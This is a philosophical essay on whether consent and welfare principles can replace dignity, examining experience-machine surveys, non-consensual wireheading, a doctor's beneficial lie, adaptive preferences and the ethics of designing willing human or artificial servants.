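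The prison result is weak evidence for this, because someone who valued reality a good deal might still prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Monaco result is better evidence, because a rich artist's life is real and presumably enjoyable. People who cared about either reality or pleasure had a reason to leave, yet half the participants chose to stay. Still, the samples were tiny (the difference between 54% and 50% is one student), and De Brigard never put Nozick's original question to the same group. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

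Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides. He asked about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and who enjoyed the machine half much more. Of roughly 80 students, 55% said that Boris would do best for himself by choosing the machine. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018, slides) breaks down the rise from 16% in Nozick's scenario. Removing distractions from the story added about 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and splitting the stranger's past equally added the last 12. The status quo therefore accounts directly for only part of the change. Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

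Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that Boris would have a much better time in the machine, so anyone who thinks that reality is good for us, but that enough pleasure is better, would also send him there. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives were equally happy and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three chose reality, and of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought it would be safer or more pleasant. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, objects that if Boris gives up no pleasure by choosing reality, even someone who is nearly certain of hedonism should choose it, just in case hedonism is false. Buscicchi calls this the freebie problem. Rowland also gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 mentioned wanting to. The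 freebie problem is a fair objection, but most of Rowland's subjects explained their choice by saying that reality matters in itself. The study cannot show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

What people mean by "reality" is also uncertain. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% would enter a machine like Nozick's, but 53% would take a daily pill that made nearly all their experiences pleasant. Buscicchi points out that the pill is a different choice because someone taking it still sees the world as it is and only feels differently about it. In Weijers's later experiments with American adults, 42% of 140 people thought they should accept a place in a machine that offered a simulated copy of everyone they liked. When the story added that their family and friends had all entered their own machines, 68% of another 101 people thought so.

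In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) infers that people matter to us more than reality does, a view quite different from hedonism. The machine offered improved versions of the same friends in both stories, so the experience of friendship inside it was the same. The stories differed in whether the real friends were still outside. If that is why more people accepted, they had been refusing partly for the sake of their real friends, whom a hedonist can value only as a source of experiences.

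In the study closest to wireheading, Inglis (2021) described a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like bliss, with no simulated life. Only 5.3% of the students surveyed at a Chinese university said this was a good future that we should want. Some of the others may have assumed that the bliss would become boring, although the description ruled this out, or may have judged whether the future was morally good rather than whether it was good for those in it.

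Taken together, the evidence makes Nozick's argument weaker than it looked in 1974, but it gives hedonism little support. The evidence also concerns voluntary entry, and a person who would happily enter the machine can still object to someone putting her in it without her consent.

### Putting someone in without asking

Suppose the doctor offers the man in the cottage a place in the machine and he declines. He would have 40 units of pleasure in the village and 100 in the machine, but running the machine would take 10 units from other people. If she connects him in his sleep, he will wake up inside it and never know. On hedonism, W(connect) = 100 − 10 = 90 and W(leave) = 40, so the welfare principle requires her to connect him. It would require this even if she had only an electrode to offer and no simulated village. A person-affecting view protected the man from being replaced by a child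 who did not yet exist, but it does not protect him here, because the 60 extra units would be his own.

By hedonistic utilitarian standards, the doctor probably ought not to join him while there is anyone left to connect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hedonistic utilitarian who went in would give up the chance to bring in others, and two blissful lives are better than one.

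Hare's warning against trusting such calculations is as sound here as it was about killing, but again it does not settle the case. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer question the intuition itself. They suggest that when we compare a real life with an equally pleasant illusion, we are influenced by the good that the real person does for others, which has no bearing on how well her own life goes. That may explain some of our preference for the real life, but it doesn't answer the man's complaint that he had refused.

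Fred Feldman has proposed another repair, a "truth-adjusted" hedonism in which pleasure counts for more when what pleases us is true. Suppose that pleasure in an illusion counts for a tenth as much. The machine's 100 units then shrink to 10, its running costs cancel them, and the doctor should leave the man in his village. But a machine six times as good would again be worth using, at 60 − 10 = 50. An electrode might escape the discount altogether, since a man who simply feels wonderful need not believe anything false. Feldman's version also gives up much of hedonism's simplicity, because it no longer holds that only experience matters.

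Preference theory does better because the man wants to live in the actual village among actual people, and connecting him defeats that desire even if he never finds out. This depends on the usual form of the theory, in which the world has to be as he wants it. If he only had to believe he had got what he wanted, the machine would satisfy him. The protection also lasts only as long as he wants these things. Olds's rats learned to work for the current within a minute or two of the first shock, so a device that delivers pleasure may also produce the desire for more of it, and deliberately giving someone that desire is a way of engineering his consent. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the common view that Nozick's case refutes hedonism but leaves preference theory untouched. One difficulty for preference theorists is that they have to agree that the machine is best for those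 who want it.

On an objective-list theory, the answer depends on the quantities. Suppose that friendship, knowledge and the other goods on the list add 60 units to the man's 40 units of pleasure. His life in the village is then worth 100, more than the machine's net 90. But if the machine's pleasure rises from 100 units to 150, the doctor should connect him. A defender of the theory could avoid this by giving the other goods absolute priority, so that no amount of pleasure could replace a friendship. But then someone in constant, untreatable pain with one friend would do better to stay out of the machine, even though many people who value reality would recommend it in such a case. A limit on how much pleasure can count would avoid that result, but its defenders would have to say where the limit falls and why pleasure beyond it is worth nothing.

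Under the consent principle, connecting the man to the machine wrongs him because he refused, whichever theory of welfare is correct and however good the machine is. The joint principle also forbids connecting him, so the reduction clearly succeeds in this case.

As with killing, the difficulty is explaining how serious the wrong is. Replacing someone's whole life with a simulation seems among the worst things one person can do to another. Yet a hedonist who ranks wrongs by harm must rank it below taking the man's bicycle, because he is 60 units better off and so has not been harmed. A preference theorist or an objective-list theorist can rank it higher, but only if the machine leaves him worse off on balance. Kant's account gives a more direct explanation, which is that the doctor replaced every purpose the man had with one of her own, when he could have told her what his purposes were.

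### Choosing to go in

Suppose a woman asks for the machine. She is competent, she understands how it works, and nobody is pressing her. The consent principle permits the doctor to connect her. If hedonism is true, the welfare principle also permits it, and may require it, if no available alternative would do more good in total. The joint principle therefore permits it in the same circumstances.

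With an objective list, the joint principle can give a different answer. If the friendships and achievements she is giving up are worth more than the bliss, connecting her fails the welfare test and the doctor must refuse. So someone can forbid this choice without mentioning dignity. But the same test would stop a surgeon from operating on a dancer so she can keep performing, if retirement would be better for her. People often choose less than the best for themselves, and we usually think others should help them or at least not interfere.

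Her consent may also be invalid. Weijers found that people who had felt depressed for more of the past week were more likely to accept the machine. He tested many traits at once and did not correct for that, so the result may be due to chance, but it is a reason to check that a volunteer's wish will last. She also cannot change her mind once she is in the machine, as patients usually can during a treatment, because she won't know she is being treated. The doctor could sensibly guard against a mistake by waking her every two years, as in Nozick's first version, and asking again, but her answer will not count for much if the machine has made her unable to care about anything else.

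Even if her consent survives all this, a Kantian can still object that she owes it to herself to refuse. Nozick called plugging in a kind of suicide, and Kant's argument against suicide seems to apply to the woman, since she gives up the capacity to set and pursue ends in exchange for a pleasant condition. In the *Groundwork*, Kant also discussed a man who neglects his talents and devotes his life to enjoyment. Kant said only that this man fails to develop his humanity, not that he destroys it. Failing to develop it breaks a less strict duty, which leaves him some choice about when and how to fulfil it.

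Which of these arguments applies depends on the machine. If it plays a programme she chose in advance, she makes no further decisions, and Kant's stricter argument is plausible. If she can still reason, choose and act within a simulated world, she has kept her rational nature and is at most neglecting some uses of it. Weijers's students did not seem to find this distinction decisive. When an early version of the Boris story said that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, 75 of 124 students (60%) favoured the machine. When he changed the story to say that people only felt as if they made such decisions, 55% did, a difference small enough to be chance.

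A liberal can answer the Kantian that a duty to oneself is strange, since the person to whom we owe something can normally release us from it. The Kantian replies that the woman owes this duty to the humanity in her, which is not hers to give away, but the liberal denies that. The liberal can also accept the duty but deny that anyone else may enforce it. Kant treated duties to oneself mainly as matters of virtue, so even if the woman is acting badly, it doesn't follow that the doctor or the state may stop her. Courts and legislatures have sometimes taken a different view of such duties, particularly at the end of life.

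The liberal view also handles particular cases more easily. De Brigard points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life, and few of us think that they have violated their own dignity. If a woman of seventy with severe nerve pain that no treatment relieves asks to spend her last years in the machine, it would be cruel to refuse her, and it is hard to see how refusing would respect her worth. Forbidding the machine only to healthy people of twenty-five would be hard to justify by appeal to dignity, because the most obvious difference between them and her is how much they have to lose. That is a matter of welfare, and dignity was supposed not to depend on how well a person's life goes.

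I would not count allowing someone to enter as a lost protection, at least where the choice is as free and well informed as in the hypothetical case.

The strongest objection to a healthy person volunteering for wireheading may be that her family depends on her. Some philosophers gave this reason when researchers asked them Nozick's question, whether they would plug into a machine that simulates a pleasant life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one who could not ignore a husband and son. This objection rests on the family's interests, so it gives no reason to stop a volunteer who has no dependents.

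## Manipulation that leaves people better off

The doctor had to wait until the man in the cottage was asleep to put him into the machine he had declined. It is usually easier to change someone's mind. Suppose another of her patients has high blood pressure. He feels well, and the tablets make him slightly dizzy. She has twice accurately explained his risk of a stroke, and he has listened and decided not to take them. She knows that he dreads going blind, so she falsely tells him that his eyes already show damage and that he will lose his sight within two years without the tablets. He never learns that she lied, takes the tablets every morning out of fear, and lives for ten good years that he would have lost to a stroke.

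### Three accounts of manipulation

Most people would say that the doctor manipulated him, though philosophers disagree about what that means. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to someone's power to decide, and coercion removes the acceptable alternatives. A manipulator leaves the alternatives in place and covertly exploits a weakness in how the person chooses among them. In one of their examples, the ride-hailing company Uber's app might tell drivers trying to log off that they were $10 short of earning $330. The target was arbitrary, but people hate to stop just short of a goal. A driver can read the message without noticing how it influences him. Similarly, the patient knows that his doctor wants him to take the tablets, but not that she invented the reason.

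Defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out some familiar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss. A doctor may also be manipulating a patient when she lets him see that his refusing a drug would upset her, even though she hides nothing.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts instead from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can each fall short of an ideal. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what we think we have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and make important things stand out. To manipulate someone is to try to move one of these away from its ideal. The doctor has given her patient a false belief and a fear that rests on it. Even if he was not frightened enough before and now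 has about the right amount of fear, he fears the wrong thing. If she had shown him a film about strokes that made him as afraid as the risk warranted, she would have moved his fear towards the ideal, and on Noggle's account she would not have manipulated him. Applying the account therefore requires knowing how much fear is appropriate, and Noggle admits that reasonable people often disagree about such things.

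The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising is a clear case. A milder one is warning people that failing to do something will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but it alarms people in a way the plain numbers would not.

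The patient is a slightly awkward case for Sunstein because the patient deliberates well. Taking the tablets would be sensible if he really were going blind. Sunstein can answer that the doctor denied the patient a fair chance to decide by keeping him from choosing in light of the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Massimo Renzo thinks the case is typical, in that manipulators usually exploit a person's reasoning for their own ends rather than disable it.

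Under all three accounts, the doctor manipulated her patient, and none requires that he end up worse off. Sunstein criticises a rival definition for excluding influence that is in the person's interest. You can, for example, be manipulated into buying a car that you come to love. The definitions therefore leave open whether beneficial manipulation is wrong.

### What the welfare principle permits

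Suppose the ten extra years are worth 30 units of welfare to the patient, while the fear and the dizziness reduce his welfare by 5. The lie then leaves him 25 units better off than leaving him alone would. The welfare principle would forbid the lie if honest persuasion could achieve the same result without the fear, but the doctor has tried that and failed. If nothing else would do as much good, the principle requires her to lie. It also requires any other manipulation whose benefit exceeds its harm when no better method is available.

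Sunstein imagines a benign manipulator who knows everything relevant and never makes mistakes, and concludes that anyone who cares only about welfare should celebrate such a person. In a table of types of manipulation, he marks highly manipulative acts by benign, informed people as acceptable on welfare grounds but objectionable on grounds of autonomy and dignity.

His main defense of the welfare view is that real manipulators are rarely like this. Following John Stuart Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that people usually know their own circumstances and tastes better than outsiders do, and that someone who manipulates when he could persuade is probably serving himself. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) concludes that Kantians and people who care only about welfare should both be prepared to call manipulation wrong, though for different reasons. This is a good argument against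 advertisers and governments, which influence people they have never met. It is weaker against the doctor, who knows much more than her patient about blood pressure, although the patient knows more about how much the dizziness bothers him. The argument does not protect the patient when the doctor does know best.

Another reply is that if patients find out that doctors lie to them, they will stop believing doctors who tell the truth. Suppose discovery would reduce welfare by 100 units through lost trust, and the chance of discovery is p. The expected value of lying is then 25 − 100p, which is positive whenever p is below a quarter. On this account, doctors should lie only if they are skilled enough to keep the chance of discovery that low. The patient therefore has less protection the better the doctor is at hiding the lie, yet most people would think that hiding a lie well makes it no better,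 and perhaps worse.

Patricia Greenspan describes the view that manipulation is wrong because it violates trust. The doctor has violated her patient's trust even if he never finds out. But the welfare principle permits an undiscovered betrayal that does enough good, just as it permitted the lying promise.

A defender of welfare might also count lost autonomy as a harm. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, consider it a deeper harm of online manipulation than any economic loss, and Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, allows that dignity might be a component of welfare. If the patient's lost autonomy counts as a harm of 10 units, the lie still leaves him 15 units better off. If it counts as 30, the doctor should tell the truth, but a sufficiently better drug would justify the lie again.

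Counting autonomy can even strengthen the case for lying. A severe stroke might have left the patient unable to speak or decide anything, so the lie probably preserved more autonomy than it took away. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives similar examples. A teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up careers and sharpens her capacity for self-criticism. A friend manipulates a woman into not going back to an abusive partner she had resolved to leave. The philosopher Sarah Buss denies that manipulation generally undermines autonomy, since its targets still make their own choices. One reply is that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve their own ends. That reply fails here, because the patient wanted to stay alive and the false belief helped him do so.

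It is also hard to accuse the doctor of treating her patient as a mere tool. Chappell argues in *The Mere Means Objection* (2023) that utilitarians do not regard anyone that way, since they would give up other valuable things, including their own interests, to spare a person harm. This reply is especially convincing here because the doctor lied entirely for her patient's sake. Renzo answers that someone who manipulates you for your own good has made your happiness her end but has not treated you as free to choose whether and how to pursue your ends. If he is right, the doctor can sincerely value her patient and still wrong him.

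### Consent to being influenced

The consent principle forbids the lie, because the patient agreed to the tablets on false information and never agreed to be lied to. The joint principle forbids it too, so in the original example consent protects the patient where welfare did not. But people constantly influence one another without consent. A friend recommends a film in an excited voice, and a man wears his best suit to an interview. If every such influence wronged its target, almost every conversation would wrong someone.

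Asking first would not solve the problem, because the question has to be worded somehow and the wording may affect the answer. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and if she gives both figures, one has to come first. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose the operation when they hear the survival figure.

The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't show that it needs no consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other. Jones, who is on his way to a job interview, takes advantage of the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse Jones. Likewise, the surgeon has to choose some wording, but it doesn't follow that she may choose it to get the answer she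 wants.

A defender of consent could accept general permission given in advance, which is sometimes genuine. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to use every technique she can think of to stop him drinking, including manipulation, and he thinks the request would justify her doing so. Even so, the husband might not have meant that she could invent a fatal diagnosis. Most general permission is also much less deliberate than his. Sunstein mentions an experiment in which Facebook tried to affect the moods of 689,003 people by showing them positive or negative stories. If accepting a website's terms counted as consent to that, a company could obtain consent to almost any influence by adding a line to its terms. Telling people about the manipulation is not enough either. Sunstein thinks audiences could fairly object to subliminal advertisements in a cinema chain's previews even if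 the chain had announced them.

Approval given afterwards does not justify manipulation either. Suppose a patient discovers after ten years that his doctor lied to him, and he thanks her for it. She could not have known that he would. If his thanks justified the lie, then the same lie, told on the same evidence, would have wronged him had he been angry instead. A manipulator who changed what people want could also make them approve of the manipulation.

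Valid consent also has a gap, because none of its conditions covers manipulation. Suppose that over several months the doctor reminds her patient, always accurately, of appointments he has missed and money he has wasted. She knows his judgment is as good as most people's, but she wants him to doubt it, and eventually he does. She then explains the tablets fully and honestly, and he agrees to take them because he no longer trusts himself to refuse. He is competent, he knows everything he needs to know about the drug, and nobody has threatened him. Assume also that the extra years are worth more than his lost confidence.

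If truthful conversation needs no consent, the joint principle permits all of this. Anyone who thinks a person's worth forbids this treatment will call it a lost protection, and I think most people with no theory of dignity would agree that the doctor wronged him. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that medical ethicists often require consent to be free of manipulation, which would cover this case. But they disagree about which influences are manipulative. On Noggle's account we need to know how much self-doubt is appropriate, and on Sunstein's how much deliberation is sufficient. These questions are narrower than the question of what dignity requires, but not much more exact.

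In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron (2016) tries to define bad manipulation in terms of welfare. He says it is designed to prevent either open-minded reflection that serves the person's own goals or the choice that such reflection would have led to. The doctor's reminders do seem designed to prevent reflection. But a welfarist can object to this only if it harms the patient, and in this case the patient benefits.

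Critics of dignity could instead use Sophie Gibert's argument that manipulation is never wrong in itself, but only because it infringes some other right. The doctor might have infringed her patient's right to make his own medical decisions. That seems plausible, but the patient did make the decision, after a full explanation. The right would have to cover how he came to make it, and Gibert's defenders would need an independent reason to think that people have such a right.

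### Acts nobody could agree to

Some Kantians ask whether a person could have consented, rather than whether he did. *Never Merely as a Means* (2023) traces this approach to Kant's example of the lying promise, in which the lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing. Onora O'Neill developed it in *Between consenting adults* (1985). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* explains her view, you can consent to being used only if you could prevent it by refusing. You can't consent to a mugging, because the mugger will take your wallet even if you refuse. You also can't consent when a repairman lies about what is wrong with your refrigerator, because you don't know what he is doing and so have no chance to refuse. Samuel Kahn observes that if you did know, you could still hand over the money, but you could not consent to being deceived, because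 a lie that both sides have arranged deceives neither of them.

O'Neill's test rightly allows ordinary influence such as the friend's excitement and the candidate's suit, which anyone can see and discount. The lie about blindness fails the test no matter how many years it adds to the patient's life. The accurate reminders also fail, because the doctor relies on her patient not realising what they are for. If he had known, he could have told her to stop. The test therefore restores the lost protection without requiring consent to every remark.

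O'Neill's test also forbids acts that seem harmless or even admirable. Someone planning a surprise party lies to his sister-in-law because she cannot keep a secret. In an example of Derek Parfit's, a murderer called Brown will kill a witness unless he believes a certain falsehood. You tell the witness the falsehood so that she will repeat it to him, because she is too poor a liar to convince him if she knows the truth. Neither woman has a chance to refuse. Andreas Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* describes police officers who tell a widow that her husband died instantly in a crash, although they know he died painfully. If O'Neill's test forbids all these lies, a principle that permits some of them is an improvement. Kahn discusses Japa Pallikkathayil's broader complaint that the test rules out every act that depends on force, coercion or deception. That would include a victim's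 shoving one mugger into another to escape.

The alcoholic cannot consent to a particular lie while his wife is telling it, but he has already agreed to be lied to. If this earlier agreement is enough, the test has to ask whether someone could have agreed beforehand to a general policy. The patient could in principle have agreed to a policy of beneficial lies too, although he did not.

### Acts people could rationally agree to

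Parfit (2004), in *What we could rationally will*, proposed that an act is permissible only if the people it affects could rationally consent to it. The test is whether they would have good enough reasons to agree, so it applies even when nobody can ask them. The witness has an excellent reason to agree to a lie that will save her life, and the sister-in-law has no serious reason to object to hers. The principle therefore permits both, which seems right.

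The patient also has a strong reason to agree, since ten good years are worth far more than some fear and dizziness. He might reasonably refuse as well, but the principle requires only that he could rationally consent. It therefore gives no grounds for objecting to the lie or to the campaign of accurate reminders. It may not even protect the man in the cottage from the machine, because if hedonism is true, he had good reason to accept the place he declined.

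Parfit rejects the theory that our reasons come from what we actually want. That theory would avoid these results, because the patient does not want to be deceived, but the principle would then fail to protect someone whose desires were so self-destructive that he could rationally consent to his own ruin. Parfit holds that our reasons come from what is worth wanting, and that they include more than self-interest.

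Passing the test does not make an act permissible, so Parfit can forbid the lie on other grounds. He also proposed a formula on which an act is right if it is permitted by principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept. If everyone accepted that doctors may lie whenever it would help, patients would have reason to doubt every frightening diagnosis, including the true ones. The formula therefore probably forbids even a lie that nobody will discover, which the welfare principle could not do. A narrower principle, allowing such lies only rarely and for very large benefits, might preserve enough trust to pass. Whether the doctor may lie to this patient would then depend on how much trust other patients would lose.

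Unlike the witness, the patient had made a decision. He had heard the facts and refused the tablets, and the doctor lied because he had refused. The lie to the witness didn't override her wishes, and she would be glad of the help. A rule against deceiving competent people out of decisions about their own bodies would forbid the doctor's lie but permit the lies to the witness and the sister-in-law. But the rule gives the patient's refusal authority even though refusing was bad for him and he had good reason to choose otherwise, so neither welfare nor rational consent can explain that authority. A defender of consent may say that adults simply have this authority and that it needs no further explanation. Kant would say that they have it because they can set ends for themselves, which is also why he thought they had dignity.

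## Consent that has been engineered

The consent principle gives each person a veto over what others do to him, but the veto protects him only if they cannot control how he uses it. The doctor lied about the tablets because her patient had refused them. If his upbringing had left him eager to do whatever doctors advise, she would not have needed to lie. Shareholders similarly rely on an auditor to check what the directors report. If the directors could raise an auditor from childhood to approve whatever they showed him, his signature would be genuine but would not protect the shareholders.

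Engineered consent is agreement that one party gets by deliberately shaping another person's desires or options. The agreement is real, and the person may give it gladly. If the shaping starts early enough, the person can be competent, informed and uncoerced when they agree.

### Fewer options and smaller wishes

Suppose a valley has three mills. The owner of one buys the other two and closes them, so that he can cut wages and run his machines without safety guards. A weaver accepts the job he offers. She understands the danger, nobody threatens her, and the job is better than having none.

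A defender of consent can reasonably say that the owner coerced the weaver by closing the other mills, which removed her acceptable alternatives. But an owner who drove rival mills out of business by making better cloth would leave her with just as little choice, and few people would call that coercion. To separate the two owners, we need to know which ways of removing someone's options are wrong. We can't work this out from the consent principle, because neither owner did anything to the weaver that required her agreement. Under the welfare principle, the closures will often be wrong, since injuries and low wages reduce welfare, but not if the merged mill produces enough to outweigh these harms.

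Ten years later, a safer mill opens in the next valley and offers the weaver a place. She turns it down because she has long since stopped wanting anything other than what she has. She now has a good alternative, so her consent looks valid even if it was not before.

The political theorist Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, called desires like hers adaptive preferences, after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He used the example against utilitarians. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him does not reduce his welfare on preference theory, even though he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition, adds that if desires adapted without limit, anything we did to people would end up satisfying their desires, so the instruction to satisfy desires would give us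 no guidance. He also notes that the fable is slightly misleading, because the fox acquires a false belief about the grapes, whereas a fox who lost his taste for them would be making no mistake. Requiring that people be informed can correct a false belief, but it cannot restore a lost taste.

Elster objected to desires that change without the person's awareness, as the fox's do, but not to deliberate changes, such as when Stoics and Buddhists train themselves to want less. Yet a woman who goes blind and gradually comes to prefer radio plays to films has not planned the change, and a broadcaster who sells her a subscription does not wrong her. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's idea concerns only a process and includes no objective notion of wellbeing. We therefore cannot use it to identify which adaptations leave people badly off.

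The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum supply such a notion. Sen observed that people who have been poor or subordinate all their lives may learn to be content with very little, so their contentment is weak evidence that they are doing well. He and Nussbaum judge lives by capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) defends a list of central capabilities and admits that it includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. She limits the paternalism by aiming only to give people these capabilities, whether or not they use them, so the weaver must have a safe job open to her but need not take it.

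That answers the mill owner in the first year. By the tenth, the weaver has the capability and chooses not to use it. Nussbaum can still question her choice, because choice as her list understands it involves more critical reasoning than many people do. This repair is plausible, but it gives up much of the exactness that made consent attractive, since somebody has to write the list and decide how much reflection is enough. The weaver may also have friends in the valley and a house she likes, and dismissing her preference as adaptive would mean ignoring her again.

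### Ann and Beth

The mill owner only had to wait, but desires can also be changed directly. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems could become very good at satisfying wants they help create. Philosophers usually discuss a cruder method. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, retells a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele about two graduate students, Ann, who works extremely hard, and Beth, who doesn't but is thriving in her own way. The dean disapproves and has Beth hypnotised until she is Ann's psychological twin in every relevant respect.

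Suppose the dean then offers both women seventy hours a week of work on his own research, and both accept with enthusiasm. Most people would say that Ann's acceptance is her own and that Beth's is suspect. Both women are in the same state when they accept, so the difference has to lie in how Beth came to be in that state.

The consent principle forbids the hypnosis, since Beth never agreed to it. A defender can add that nobody may rely on an agreement he produced by doing something to a person without her consent. This protects Beth and keeps the principle fairly exact, but it works only because Beth existed before the hypnosis and could have refused it.

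### The animal that wants to be eaten

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state breeds a caste called the Deltas for menial work. Their keepers show them flowers as babies and then give them electric shocks, so that they will grow up hating nature and stay in the factories. The babies exist before the shocks and plainly dislike them, so someone could object on their behalf. Douglas Adams removed this ground for objection in his comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980). A large bovine animal, bred to have human-level intelligence and to want to be eaten, comes to the table and recommends parts of its own body. Arthur Dent, a visitor from Earth, is appalled and asks for a salad. His friend Zaphod orders four rare steaks, and the animal leaves to shoot itself.

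NHSEB's *The Cow at the End of the Universe*, a discussion case for a school ethics competition, raises the possibility that the animal's offer of itself as dinner is evidence of irrationality or ignorance, which would cast doubt on its competence to agree. But the animal can describe its options, argue for the one it prefers and carry out a plan, as it did by force-feeding itself for months. Someone who infers incompetence from the choice alone could cancel any agreement he found bizarre.

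Adams's animal is also well informed. It knows that it will die and how the kitchen will cook it, and we can suppose it also knows why its breeders gave it this desire. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, describe a similar case called Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built to plunge into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission. Sun Probe knows all this about itself and joyfully approves. No one coerces Adams's animal, either. It is free to return to its pasture, but it would be bitterly disappointed if it had to.

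Suppose that being eaten is worth 20 units of welfare to the animal and the steaks are worth 10 to the diners. If the diners refuse, the animal will be unhappy for the rest of its life, lowering its welfare by 5 units, and the salads they eat instead will be worth 2 to them. Total welfare is then W(eat) = 20 + 10 = 30 or W(refuse) = −5 + 2 = −3. Killing the animal passes both the welfare test and the consent test, so the joint principle permits it.

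Schwitzgebel and Garza set aside the objection that the breeders should have created an animal that loved grass and lived happily for years, partly because resources might be so scarce that the breeders' animal could exist only briefly or not at all. In that case breeding it also passes the welfare test, and the breeders could not have sought its consent before it existed.

Anyone who thinks persons have dignity will say that the breeders made a person to put it on a menu at a price. Arthur's disgust is widely shared. Even the philosopher Steve Petersen, who defends designing people to serve us, thinks creating this animal would probably be wrong.

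### Petersen's willing servants

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building artificial persons who want to do work that humans find unpleasant. He distinguishes this from slavery, which he takes to involve forcing people to work against their will. He agrees that rewriting an existing person's desires is wrong, but his servants would have wanted to serve from the beginning. He also argues that few ethical theories can explain what would be wrong with engineering humans in the same way.

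In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines the Person-o-Matic, a machine that can make a person to almost any specification, out of flesh or metal. Few people could explain why it would be wrong to use it to make someone much like us, or someone born with a passion for mathematics. Natural selection might one day produce people with that passion, and they would surely be free. The machine could make an exact duplicate of one of them. If the duplicate is not free, then two otherwise identical people can differ in freedom just because of where they came from, which Petersen finds hard to believe. He then reasons the same way about someone who loves to help others, and finally about someone who loves to do laundry.

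Petersen denies that the launderer's makers use her merely as a means, because she is pursuing an end of her own, and a decent one. He also argues to Kantians that if she is capable of autonomy, we respect it by letting her do what she wants, and if she isn't, giving her laundry can't wrong her any more than it can wrong a washing machine. He doesn't think her desires would imprison her. Gandhi could reason himself out of eating, and a launderer who reasoned herself out of doing laundry would have to be free to leave.

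The argument from duplicates conflicts with most people's judgment about Beth, who is also a psychological duplicate of someone free. Petersen can say that the dean wronged the old Beth and that the new Beth is as free as Ann. But that would mean the dean may keep the new Beth as his assistant once he has been punished for the hypnosis.

### Servants who would not otherwise exist

Some critics object that a life of laundry is unfulfilling. Petersen doubts it, but he grants the point for the sake of argument and asks who has been wronged. Without the love of laundry, there would have been a different person or nobody, not the same launderer living more happily as a sculptor. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit's example of the two women also illustrates. Petersen accepts that it might be wrong to create a launderer in place of a sculptor who would have a better life, but he sees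 nothing wrong with creating both. He argues that if it were wrong to add a worthwhile life because better ones are possible, we should also try to prevent the birth of dolphins.

Bales replies that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room may do her no harm on balance, but he should not have done it. In a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a couple have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. Most people think this is wrong even if the child would rather be a slave than never have lived. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, adds the case of parents who have a child on the understanding that they will give it a happy life, then painlessly kill it at nine to save money for other things.

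These examples show that people can have a complaint against those who gave them a life worth living, but not that a willing servant has one. The slave will want to be free, and the nine-year-old will want to be ten, so the consent principle already condemns what happens to them. The launderer doesn't want anything she is denied. Bales therefore also relies on Doran Smolkin's claim that we wrong people by creating them without some of the central goods a flourishing life requires. Autonomy is one of these goods, so the dispute is over whether a willing servant lacks it.

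### Autonomy without frustration

Bales concedes almost everything Petersen could ask for. His servants are about as intelligent as people, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral, can leave whenever they like, and have wanted to serve since they came into existence. He also stipulates that they have no desires unconnected with serving, and much of his own argument depends on this condition.

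He makes two assumptions about autonomy and acknowledges that both are controversial. The first is that autonomy depends partly on a person's relations with others. A slave lacks autonomy because of his relation to his owner, not only because of what goes on in his mind. The second, which Petersen rejects, is that autonomy depends on a person's history, as Mele's story suggests.

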